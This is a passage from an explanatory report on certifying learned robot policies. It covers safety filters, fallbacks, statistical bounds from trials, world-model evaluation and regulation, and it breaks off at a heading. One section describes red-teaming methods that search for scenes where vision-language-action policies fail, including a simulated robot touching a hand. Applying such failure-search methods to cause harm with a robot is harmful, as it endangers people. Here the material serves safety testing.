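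They then tested the filter on the physical arm, with objects moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees. The policy succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs on its own and in all 50 runs of each task with the filter. On recorded data, the filter gave an average of 0.41 seconds of warning and classified 0.84% of unsafe cases as safe.

A filter has to find a better action as well as recognize a bad one, and two other methods in the same study fell short of this. Disagreement among five copies of the policy was barely better than chance at finding unsafe states, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. Another learned safety function recognized unsafe states almost as well as TAIL-Safe, but its score barely changed around them, so it gave little indication of which change would help, and its corrections worked only 6.9% of the time.

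In this study, "safe" means that the policy will probably complete its task. The score doesn't account for people, so the filter could approve a successful grasp that traps someone's fingers. The simulated copy also modeled contact slightly too favorably, so it predicted success for some grasps that failed in reality. Ahmed and Begum warn that the filter's estimates become unreliable when objects are farther from their usual places than they were in the tests. As a last resort, the filter halts the robot, which is not always safe.

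### When stopping is safe

Stopping is a good fallback if the robot and its surroundings can stay as they are until help arrives. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

A delivery robot that stops on a sidewalk can usually wait several minutes for an operator to respond. It should still leave enough room for a wheelchair, which may mean moving to one side before it stops.

If a robot's policy fails in the middle of a road, stopping there can be dangerous. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 21 metres during a driver's 1.5-second reaction time, then another 14 metres while braking. If a parked van hides the robot until the car is 25 metres away, the driver can't stop in time. The robot should normally continue to the nearer curb, but it can't rely on the policy that has just failed. It needs a backup controller that can drive straight to the curb and avoid obstacles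 with its own sensors. A robot without this backup shouldn't enter the road unless an expert is ready to take over.

If a surgical robot freezes during an incision, the patient keeps breathing, and tissue that moves 5 millimetres with each breath could push against the still blade and lengthen the cut. Pulling the blade out the way it went in may be safer. But if the instrument is clamping a blood vessel, letting go could cause bleeding, so the robot should keep its grip and follow the tissue's movement. The right fallback depends on the instrument and the stage of the operation, so a surgeon should choose it for each stage in advance.

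A robot holding a load can stop by cutting the power, locking its brakes or using its motors to hold a position. An arm without brakes sinks when it loses power, and some grippers open. Braking suddenly can spill a bowl of hot soup, and holding the bowl above someone's lap leaves that person in danger. A better fallback is to lower the bowl slowly onto a clear surface, which the robot should identify before it lifts anything.

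### How much time is left after an alarm

An expert can prevent harm only if they act within the time left after the alarm:

time left = time from first error to harm − detection delay

Suppose a remote expert is standing by. The alarm takes 0.5 seconds to reach them, and they need 1.5 seconds to notice it, 5 seconds to understand the scene and 3 seconds to take control and correct the robot, for a total of 10 seconds. The table compares this with automatic fallbacks, assuming the detector needs 1 second, about the average in the surgical study. All the other figures are illustrative.

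| Situation | Time from error to harm | Time left after alarm | Remote expert (10 s) | Automatic fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot blocks a sidewalk | 300 s | 299 s | In time | Stop and wait |
| Robot freezes in a road as a car approaches | 6 s | 5 s | Too late | Drive 3 m to the curb: 2.7 s, in time |
| Tray slowly slips from the gripper | 4 s | 3 s | Too late | Lower it 30 cm: 1.5 s, in time |
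| Blade moves at 1 mm/s toward an artery 2 mm away | 2 s | 1 s | Too late | Stop the blade: 0.2 s, in time |
| Same blade moves at 3 mm/s | 0.7 s | None | Too late | Too late |

The remote expert is fast enough only on the sidewalk. Better equipment wouldn't help much, since even an instant connection would save only half a second. Sharing the expert among several robots makes the delay longer because some calls must wait for others to finish.

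In the last row, the blade reaches the artery before the alarm sounds, so no response can help. The robot needs an earlier warning or has to move more slowly. If the blade keeps its speed until it stops, the highest safe speed is

distance to harm / (detection delay + stopping time)

which is 2/(1 + 0.2), or about 1.7 millimetres per second. This calculation shouldn't rely on the average delay, because many alarms take longer. With the 3.4-second delay that Huang and colleagues measured for unfamiliar needle positions, the limit drops to less than 0.6 millimetres per second. Even that covers only failures that the detector finds. For the rest, the robot needs protection that doesn't depend on an alarm, such as a fixed boundary that the blade can't cross.

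When the expert may respond too slowly, the robot should start its fallback as soon as the alarm sounds and call for help at the same time. The expert can take over once the robot has reached the curb or put down the tray. If the robot waited for an answer, a lost network connection could leave it in the road with nobody in control.

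## How much testing shows that a policy is safe enough

Every part of such a system, from the policy to the fallback, fails at some rate that engineers can only estimate from test runs. A perfect record doesn't mean the rate is zero, because a robot that fails in one run out of ten still has a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure.

### The binomial bound

If a policy fails each run independently with probability p, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is

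p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If k runs fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest rate p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is at least 5%.

ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts at the ring task with an expert available, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its failure rate. TAIL-Safe succeeded in all 50 of its attempts, which gives 5.8%. Other formulas give slightly different answers. Gao and colleagues calculate 16.8% for 20 successes in 20 trials because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, an approximation. For ten successes in ten trials, it gives a lower bound of 72% on the success rate, compared with 74% from the formula above.

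The table shows how many trials it takes to put the upper bound at or below a chosen rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | With no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A good policy can easily fail the strictest test. A policy that fails once in 2,000 runs on average has half the failure rate that the last row allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure.

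The engineer also has to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose they plan 2,995 runs, see one failure, and continue to 4,742 to try to pass under the second column, which allows one failure. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, which raises its chance of being wrongly accepted from 5% to 7.6%.

### Tighter bounds and new surroundings

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, looked for the tightest possible bound on a policy's success rate for a given number of trials. Because the number of successes is a whole number, the ordinary bound is usually more cautious than its stated 95% confidence requires. Their method removes the extra caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count.

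The random number is awkward for a safety claim because it changes the bound even when the test results are the same. With 20 successes in 20 trials and a random number u between 0 and 1, the lower bound on the success rate is (0.05/(1 − u))^(1/20). It is 86.1% if u is 0 and 89.1% if u is 0.5. If u is above 0.95, which happens in one analysis in 20, the method sets the bound to 100%, which amounts to a claim that the policy never fails. This is still consistent with 95% confidence, but the ordinary bound is a better choice when a wrong claim could injure someone.

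The hardware tests matter more for safety than the tighter formula. Vincent and colleagues took a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table, and ran it 50 times in each of two settings with added objects. When none of the added objects were red, the policy succeeded 38 times, which gives a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. When one of them was a red mug, it succeeded only 4 times, for a lower bound of 3.5%. The robot tended to move toward the mug but often failed to grasp it.

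The researchers had guessed in advance which setting would be harmful, but such guesses are often unreliable. When they changed the colors of objects or backgrounds in five simulated tasks, the policy did much worse in two and about the same in the other three, with no obvious pattern. They recommend testing directly in each new setting, because a bound from one setting doesn't carry over to another.

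### Bounding the cost of the worst runs

A bound on the failure rate doesn't distinguish a dropped ring from an injury. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derived bounds on both the failure probability and CVaR, the average cost of the worst runs. Their CVaR bound uses the costs of n simulated runs and the largest cost C that any run can have. If none of the simulated runs had any cost, the 95% bound for the worst share s of runs simplifies to

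CVaR ≤ C · ε/s, where ε = √(ln 20 / 2n)

For the worst 5% of runs, the bound is no better than C until the number of runs, n, reaches 600. For the worst 1%, n must reach about 15,000.

Suppose a run can cost at most $10,000 and none of 10,000 simulated runs has any cost. The general formula then bounds the CVaR of the worst 5% at about $2,450. The binomial bound is much tighter here because it limits the share of runs with any cost to at most 0.03%, so the CVaR is at most 0.0003 · $10,000 / 0.05, or $60. The general formula is more useful when many runs have costs of different sizes.

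Both calculations need C, the upper limit on cost. Without it, an accident too rare to appear in the tests could still have a high enough cost to raise CVaR to any level. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager note that an engineer can impose a limit by capping the cost function. That works for an abstract penalty, but if the harm from a real injury can exceed the cap, the bound leaves out part of the harm it should measure.

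The guarantees also hold only if the simulator matches reality. If the real failure rate may exceed the simulated one by up to α, the engineer has to add α to the bound. If α is one percentage point, no number of simulated runs can show that the real failure rate is below 1%.

### Combining real and simulated runs

Real trials can measure how far a simulator is off. In SureSim, the method that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, engineers run some tests both on the physical robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. A simple version of the estimate is

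real performance ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired tests

Suppose the policy averages 0.80 on the real robot and 0.87 in simulation in the paired tests, and 0.90 in the additional simulations. Subtracting the 0.07 gap from 0.90 gives an estimate of 0.83 for the real robot. A confidence interval then accounts for the uncertainty in both the average gap and the 0.90 average.

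Badithela and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to move other objects. Real and simulated scores for the same object had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 16 points wide, compared with 18.7 points for the real tests alone. Narrowing the interval that much without simulation would have taken over 25% more real tests. For a version of the π0 model with a correlation of 0.59, the saving in real tests was over 20%. When they left out the starting position that was hardest for π0, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation no longer reduced the number of real tests needed.

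The method requires the paired tests to be a random sample of the situations the robot will meet. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, to represent that range. Even unlimited simulation can't remove the uncertainty in the correction, because that uncertainty comes from the small number of real tests. An interval 16 points wide can't support a claim about a failure rate of one in 1,000 runs. If none of the real tests includes an injury, the correction also can't account for injuries that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

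### Testing inside a learned world model

Building a physics simulator for every kitchen would take enormous effort, but a learned world model needs only an image of the scene. The policy responds to the camera images that the world model predicts, and a person or another model judges whether the resulting video shows the policy succeeding.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) checked this approach against more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions. The world model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. It also predicted that unfamiliar objects to manipulate would hurt performance most, followed by a new background and then extra objects on the table. Each test lasted only eight seconds, and the model had trouble simulating contact. In one video, a new object appeared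 from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

Several groups have since reported very close agreement. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, found a correlation of 0.989 between success in their world model and success on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies and 540 evaluations.

However, correlation is a poor guide to safety, because a world model that underestimated every policy's failure rate by half would still have a correlation of exactly 1 between its success rates and the real ones. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists the "risk profile" among the things a world model should preserve, but its main measure of agreement is also the correlation between success rates.

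Studies that compare success rates directly find that world models can underrate or overrate a policy. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies in a world model and in the physics simulator that the model was meant to reproduce. The success rates differed by 2.8 percentage points on average and by up to 7. A second world model underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that older world models overrated weak policies because they often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. The line fitted to those results implies that a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The new world model in *DreamTrue* reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Even the smallest of these average errors, 2.8 points, is 28 times the 0.1% failure rate that an engineer might want to demonstrate.

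Predictions for single runs are less accurate than predictions of averages over many runs. The best model in *WorldLine* (2026) correctly predicted success or failure for 74% of runs. If its error rate were the same for successful and failed runs, a policy that never failed would appear to fail in 26% of runs. Some of these errors may come from the model that judges the videos, which is why *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) tests its judge separately.

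A world model may also be accurate for the policies used to check it but wrong for the next one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new policy may visit unfamiliar states or exploit a flaw in the model. World models are therefore useful for choosing which policies to test on real robots, but none of these results justifies using one to certify a low injury rate.

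### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its runs on situations the policy handles well. A search instead uses the results so far to choose harder ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, built a search called Q-DEG that varies 25 numbers in a simulator, including object positions, lighting, colors and the camera's position:

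1. The program proposes eight scenes and repairs any that no longer fit the instruction. For example, it moves a bowl back if the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate.
2. The policy attempts each scene four times.
3. The program sorts the scenes by the policy's internal features at the start of the run, so that it keeps different kinds of difficult scenes and not many copies of one.
4. It proposes new scenes that resemble those with high failure rates or unusual features.

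Q-DEG is designed to improve policies, so it searches for scenes in which the policy sometimes succeeds and can supply new training data. It gives a scene in which all four attempts fail the same score as one in which none fail. A safety team would need to change this rule, because scenes in which the policy always fails may be the most dangerous.

The Gemini Robotics Team used its world model to look for unsafe behavior without endangering anyone. It edited hazards into images of a robot's table and watched what the policy did. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block, and closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it when told to close the laptop. The team reproduced both failures on a physical robot with props. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) varied the shapes of objects instead, and found that small changes caused catastrophic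 failures that standard tests had missed.

A search can prove that a dangerous failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen in use. Importance sampling can estimate this if the engineer knows how common each situation is. Each test result gets the weight

w = (how often the situation occurs in use) / (how often the engineer tests it)

Suppose a delivery robot meets thick fog on one trip in 1,000, fails on 20% of those trips and never fails otherwise. Ordinary testing would produce one failure per 5,000 trips on average. If half of 1,000 simulated trips are in fog, about 100 trips will fail. Each failure is weighted by the real frequency of fog divided by its simulated frequency, or 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 100 · 0.002 / 1,000, which is also one in 5,000, but it is based on far more failures than 1,000 ordinary trips would produce.

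If fog actually occurs on 1% of trips, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The search may also miss a whole type of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three separate failure regions, where an adaptive method tends to miss the third and gives a biased estimate. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use similar weights to correct training data. Reweighting can't restore situations that nobody selected, so they give every candidate situation some chance of selection. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also mixes ordinary sampling with the search, which limits the weight of any one result and allows a high-confidence bound.

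Subset simulation is another way to estimate a rare failure rate. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains that the method splits the rare event into a series of more common ones. If a gripper comes within 20 centimetres of a person's hand in 10% of runs, within 10 centimetres in 10% of those, and touches the hand in 10% of those, the contact rate is 0.1%. The estimate can be badly wrong if any stage has too few samples. The method also requires a measurable sign that a failure is approaching, which a sudden software fault may not give.

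### Comparing two policies with fewer trials

Developers often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one, and finding out can take many trials. According to Gao and colleagues, a standard test needs about 356 trials per policy to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70% reliably. A sequential test can stop earlier if the difference is large.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed such a test, STEP, for trials that either succeed or fail. The engineer chooses an error rate and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, a rule calculated in advance determines whether to declare a winner or continue. The rule accounts for these repeated checks, so stopping early doesn't raise the error rate. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

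Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial scores. Their test, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value X = 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

X ← X · (1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score))

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ controls how strongly one result changes the evidence. The test declares the new policy better when X reaches 20. If the new policy isn't better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, X would pass 20 after eight pairs in a row in which the new policy scores 1 and the old one scores 0, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. N-SCORE adjusts ξ during the test to reach a decision sooner.

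A conventional comparison used 500 trials across five physical tasks. On the same data, STEP would have needed 376 trials, and N-SCORE with partial scores would have needed 286. Both methods left the same task undecided.

These savings apply to finding the better policy, which may still be unsafe. Partial scores can also hide harm. A robot that completes five of six steps and then burns someone gets a higher score than one that stops safely after the second step. In a risk-sensitive task, the engineer should compare harm separately.

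### Where the guarantees end

All the bounds from random trials assume that test runs are drawn from the same conditions as real use. Pooling results across tasks can hide a violation of this assumption. If a policy succeeds in all 20 attempts at each of nine tasks and fails all 20 attempts at a tenth, its pooled success rate is 90%, but a customer who mainly needs the tenth task will see it fail most of the time. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) pools tasks in this way for its summary plots and notes that this treats their outcomes as exchangeable. Retraining causes a similar problem, because a bound from earlier test runs applies only to the policy that was tested.

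Trials on the same afternoon share the lighting, the camera calibration and the person who resets the objects, so their results may be correlated. If the results in a group of N trials have an average correlation ρ, the group is worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent trials. (He and colleagues use the same relationship for training examples.) Suppose an engineer runs 3,000 trials in 60 sessions of 50, with a correlation of 0.1 within each session. Each session is worth about 8.5 independent trials, for a total of about 508. With no failures, the upper bound is then roughly 0.6% instead of 0.1%. More sessions with fewer trials in each would give better evidence for the same work.

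The way people run and score the tests can also bias the results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol in which the team writes the success criteria beforehand, someone who didn't write them scores the runs, and the policies alternate within a session without the scorer knowing which is which.

Choosing the best of many policies makes a bound too optimistic, since the winner may have been lucky. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager show that if a developer calculates 95% upper bounds on the failure rates of m policies and picks the policy with the lowest bound, the guaranteed confidence can fall to 0.95^m, or 60% for ten policies. With ten policies, restoring 95% confidence in a failure rate below 0.1% would take 5,273 failure-free trials of each policy instead of 2,995. It usually takes fewer trials to choose a policy first and then test only that one, with 2,995 fresh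 trials.

Severe failures may be too rare to measure by direct testing. Suppose a kitchen robot fails in 1% of runs and one failure in 1,000 injures someone. To show directly that injuries occur in fewer than one run in 100,000, engineers would need almost 300,000 runs without an injury. At three minutes each, one robot would need about 1.7 years of nonstop testing. Engineers therefore have to estimate such a rate from how often each step leading to the harm occurs.

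### Testing the expert and the safeguards

With an expert on call, those steps include the alarm, the expert's response and the fallback. Suppose an alarm starts the fallback and calls the expert at the same time, and either can prevent the harm. If there is no alarm, neither acts and the failure does harm. The harm rate per run is then

f · (m + (1 − m) · ℓ · b)

where f is the chance that the policy fails, m is the chance that the detector misses the failure, ℓ is the chance that the expert responds too late, and b is the chance that the fallback fails.

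The test results in the table are invented. Each upper bound has 98.75% confidence, so all four hold together with at least 95% confidence.

| Step | Test result | Measured rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fails (f) | 20 of 1,000 runs | 2% | 3.2% |
| Detector misses the failure (m) | 3 of 60 staged failures | 5% | 15.4% |
| Expert responds too late (ℓ) | 40 of 200 drills | 20% | 27.2% |
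| Fallback fails (b) | 5 of 100 drills | 5% | 12.3% |
| **Harm per run** | from the formula | 0.12% | 0.59% |

The measured rates give about one harmful run in 840, but the tests only rule out rates above about one in 170. The expert and the fallback can't help when there is no alarm, so multiplying the four measured rates, which gives one in 100,000, understates the risk.

Missed alarms account for 84% of the harm in this example. Halving them would reduce the measured harm rate by 42%, while halving the number of late responses would reduce it by only 8%. This company should improve its detector before it hires more operators.

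False alarms also cause harm. If the detector raises a false alarm in 3% of successful runs and an unnecessary fallback does harm 1% of the time, false alarms add 0.03 percentage points to the harm rate, a quarter of the original figure.

Testing the steps separately lets engineers stage the dangerous ones with dummies, but the tests have to resemble real use. Staged failures can be easier to detect than natural ones, as they were in the surgical detector study. An operator who knows a drill is coming will probably respond faster than one who has had no calls for three hours, so drills should come without warning during ordinary shifts. If an expert is present while engineers measure f, counting every takeover as a failure gives a cautious estimate, as long as the expert doesn't miss failures.

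### When one cause defeats every safeguard

The calculation above also assumes that the steps fail independently, but a dirty camera lens can affect all of them at once. The policy misjudges a distance, the detector uses the same blurred image and raises no alarm, the operator needs longer to understand the scene, and the fallback can't find a clear place to put the load down.

Suppose the lens is dirty in 5% of runs. The rates in this table have the same averages as the measured rates above.

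| | Clean lens (95% of runs) | Dirty lens (5% of runs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fails | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Detector misses the failure | 3% | 43% | 5% |
| Expert responds too late | 17% | 77% | 20% |
| Fallback fails | 3% | 43% | 5% |
| **Harm per run** | 0.03% | 13% | **0.68%** |

The true harm rate is 0.68%, or one run in 146. That is almost six times the figure from the measured averages and above the upper bound of 0.59%. The confidence bounds account for chance in each test, but not for a cause that makes all the steps fail together. About 95% of the harm comes from the 5% of runs with a dirty lens.

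The formula still works if engineers measure each safeguard's failure rate in the runs where that safeguard is needed. About half of the policy's failures happen with a dirty lens, so the detector misses 24% of natural failures, not 5%. When it does detect a failure, the expert is late 41% of the time, and the fallback then fails 33% of the time. Putting these rates into the formula gives 0.68%. But at a policy failure rate of 2%, it takes about 3,000 runs to collect 60 natural failures.

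Engineers can get by with fewer test runs if they identify shared causes in advance, create them deliberately, and test the whole chain under each one. In this example, 100 staged runs with a dirty lens would produce about 13 harmful outcomes, while 100 with a clean lens would most likely produce none. Engineers can then weight the results by how often the lens is dirty in use, as in importance sampling.

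## From test results to permission to operate

Test results describe one version of a robot under the conditions of the test. Before the robot works among people, its developer has to show why those results justify the planned use, usually with a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular kind of environment.

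### What a safety case contains

A safety case for a delivery robot could have these parts:

- Operating conditions: the robot drives on the sidewalks of one district, in daylight and without snow, at up to 6 km/h.
- Hazards: it could hit a pedestrian, tip over at a curb or get stuck in the path of a vehicle.
- Claims: each hazard needs a statement specific enough to test, such as "the robot stops in time if a pedestrian steps out 2 metres ahead".
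- Evidence: the developer supports each claim with test runs, drills, calculations or records of earlier use.
- Remaining risk: the developer states how much harm it still expects and who has agreed to accept it.

The evidence holds only under the stated operating conditions. If those conditions exclude snow and it starts to snow, the robot has to detect the snow and move out of the way, and the developer also needs evidence that it will do so.

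Published methods help engineers build such an argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers the learned component. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* divides the work into six stages. Engineers define the component's role, set its safety requirements, and then collect evidence about the data, training, tests and installation in the full system. For an imitation-trained policy, the evidence about the data should show whether the demonstrations include recoveries from mistakes.

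The gate, the fallback and the expert are outside the learned policy, so they need a broader method. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, an eight-stage method from the same research program that covers the whole system in its surroundings.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), better known as UL 4600, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), used light road vehicles as the example, but many of its checklists also suit other autonomous machines. UL considers the standard's requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add any others their product needs.

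A company doesn't receive a certificate for meeting UL 4600. It audits itself and an independent assessor reviews the result, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The assessor may be a company employee, although Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write the standard, recommends an outside firm.

### A worked example: calling the expert in time

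Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a tram line, and its wheels sometimes jam in the groove beside the rail. The fallback can't free them, but a remote operator can by rocking the robot back and forth. The robot starts to cross only when no tram is close, which leaves at least 50 seconds between a jam and the next tram. The operator needs 10 seconds to take control and 20 seconds to free the wheels, so "in time" means the robot calls the operator within 20 seconds of the jam.

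The claim that the operator will clear the track in time depends on four smaller claims. The results in this table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| No tram arrives within 50 seconds of a jam | Signal records from the tram company | An unscheduled tram |
| The robot calls within 20 seconds | 98 of 100 staged jams | Spinning wheels that the robot mistakes for progress |
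| The operator takes control within 10 seconds | 190 of 200 unannounced drills | Several robots calling at once |
| The operator frees the wheels within 20 seconds | 57 of 60 drills | Ice in the groove |

For the second claim, the evidence has to include the time of each call, since an ordinary detection rate would also count late ones.

The last three claims failed in 2%, 5% and 5% of tests, so up to 12% of jams could leave the robot on the track for too long. If one crossing in 10,000 ends in a jam and the fleet makes 1,000 crossings a day, a robot could be in a tram's way about once every 83 days. The true rate could be higher, because the failure rates are measured averages. The company shouldn't use this crossing, even though the robot called in time in 98% of jams. It could choose another route or have jammed robots trigger the tram line's stop signal directly.

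UL wrote UL 4600 for vehicles that don't need human supervision or intervention in normal operation. A developer can use the standard's method to examine the expert's role, but its basic assumption doesn't hold for a robot that regularly needs an operator to prevent accidents.

### Limiting harm without certifying the policy

A safety case is easier to make if the robot can't do much harm whatever its policy does. Many rules therefore limit a robot's force, speed or mass, keep it away from people, or require a stop function that works independently of the policy. A robot of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², so halving its mass halves the energy, while halving its speed cuts the energy to a quarter.

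A separation rule makes the robot stop before a person can reach it. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second toward an arm that is moving toward them at 0.5 metres per second. The safety system needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 64 centimetres and the arm about 13, so the system has to start reacting while they are still at least 77 centimetres apart. This calculation is the same for every policy. The rule requires a reliable sensor, which should be separate from the policy's camera so that one dirty lens can't disable both.

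South Korea's certification of outdoor robots includes such limits. Ko (2026), in *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*, reports that certified robots weighing more than 100 kilograms may travel at no more than 10 km/h. Woowa Brothers, which runs the Baemin delivery service, made its new robot 8% lighter, which brought it below 100 kilograms and allowed it to travel at up to 15 km/h. The company obtained a license for the new model in July 2026.

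A robot that meets the weight limit can still be more dangerous than a heavier one if it moves faster. At 15 km/h, a 100-kilogram robot has about 870 joules of energy. A 108-kilogram robot, probably close to the weight of the old model, has about 420 joules at 10 km/h. If both brake at 2 metres per second squared, the new robot needs 4.3 metres to stop and the old one 1.9. The rule limits the harm from a collision, whether the robot runs a learned policy or a hand-written program, but it doesn't show how often either one will hit somebody.

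### Industrial robots under ISO 10218

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) is the revised first part of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. It excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover a surgical robot, a delivery robot or a robot that folds laundry at home.

ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* lists the main changes to the standard. It now sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and it specifies how to measure the maximum force of Class I robots. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and rules for robots that share a workspace with people. The standard's second part covers complete installations and, according to The Robot Report, emphasizes risk assessment.

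The standard protects people mainly through guards, limits and stop functions, so it doesn't require an expert to watch the robot's every step. ISO doesn't approve individual robots, so there is no ISO approval to renew after retraining. But if a retrained policy moves the arm in new ways, whoever runs the installation should check whether the old risk assessment still applies.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

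The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) has more specific rules for autonomous machines. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. It excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It also doesn't cover risks from traffic on public roads, so a delivery robot would have to meet other rules as well.

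Where relevant, European Union law requires an autonomous mobile machine to have a supervisory function that alerts a remote supervisor to present or impending dangers. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, and the law directs manufacturers to avoid monitoring tasks that need long concentration. But the machine may not run while the supervisory function is off, and it must perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor is giving it orders.

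The supervisor may use this function only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position. An expert who takes over to finish a delivery does more than that, so a manufacturer that wants to allow this would probably also have to meet the rules for remote-controlled machines. Those machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control or the control signal disappears for too long.

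The manufacturer must cover the software updates it foresees in its risk assessment. An unplanned change counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates or increases a risk and therefore requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a machine meets the rules. The machine's log of safety-software versions must go back five years. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. A company can retrain a policy in the laboratory and release it after testing, but these rules make it hard to operate a robot that updates itself after every correction.

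According to a European Parliament summary, the products that an outside body must assess include safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A learned detector that stops the robot to protect people could belong to this group. The policy it monitors might not, because the policy's purpose is to do the task. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term may cover only models that keep learning in use, or also models that developers train once and then freeze.

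### The EU AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Under the same amendment, these duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on human oversight, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The oversight rules require that people can understand a system's limits, override it and bring it to a safe stop.

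Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* opposes the change because workers can die when an AI-based safety system fails. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) in effect replies that the EU has moved the duties rather than dropped them, and that machines must still meet the general safety requirements in the meantime. Both points are fair. Until the Commission writes the new requirements, nobody can tell whether they will protect workers as well as the Act would have.

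### Surgical robots

Medical device law covers surgical robots. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no separate approval route for autonomy and judges each device by its intended use and risks. It has cleared robots that perform part of an operation by themselves, such as TSolution One, which mills bone for a knee replacement along a path the surgeon approves beforehand. An imitation-trained policy chooses its movements from the camera image as it goes, so the surgeon has no complete path to approve. The manufacturer would need other evidence that the surgeon can supervise it, such as tests of how quickly surgeons notice and stop a wrong movement.

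US law lets the FDA approve some retraining in advance. When the agency authorizes a device, it can also authorize a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the planned changes, the tests they must pass and their possible effects on safety. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A plan might cover retraining a policy to grasp tissue more reliably, but not teaching it a new operation.

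In the EU, an independent body assesses surgical robots before sale and must approve later changes that could affect their safety. The AI Act will add more duties. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* listed medical devices among the products that would have to comply from August 2028 under the proposed delay, and the final law kept that date for them. Models already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the new duties unless their design changes significantly. A manufacturer could therefore have a reason to keep selling an old policy when it has a safer one.

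### Retraining after approval

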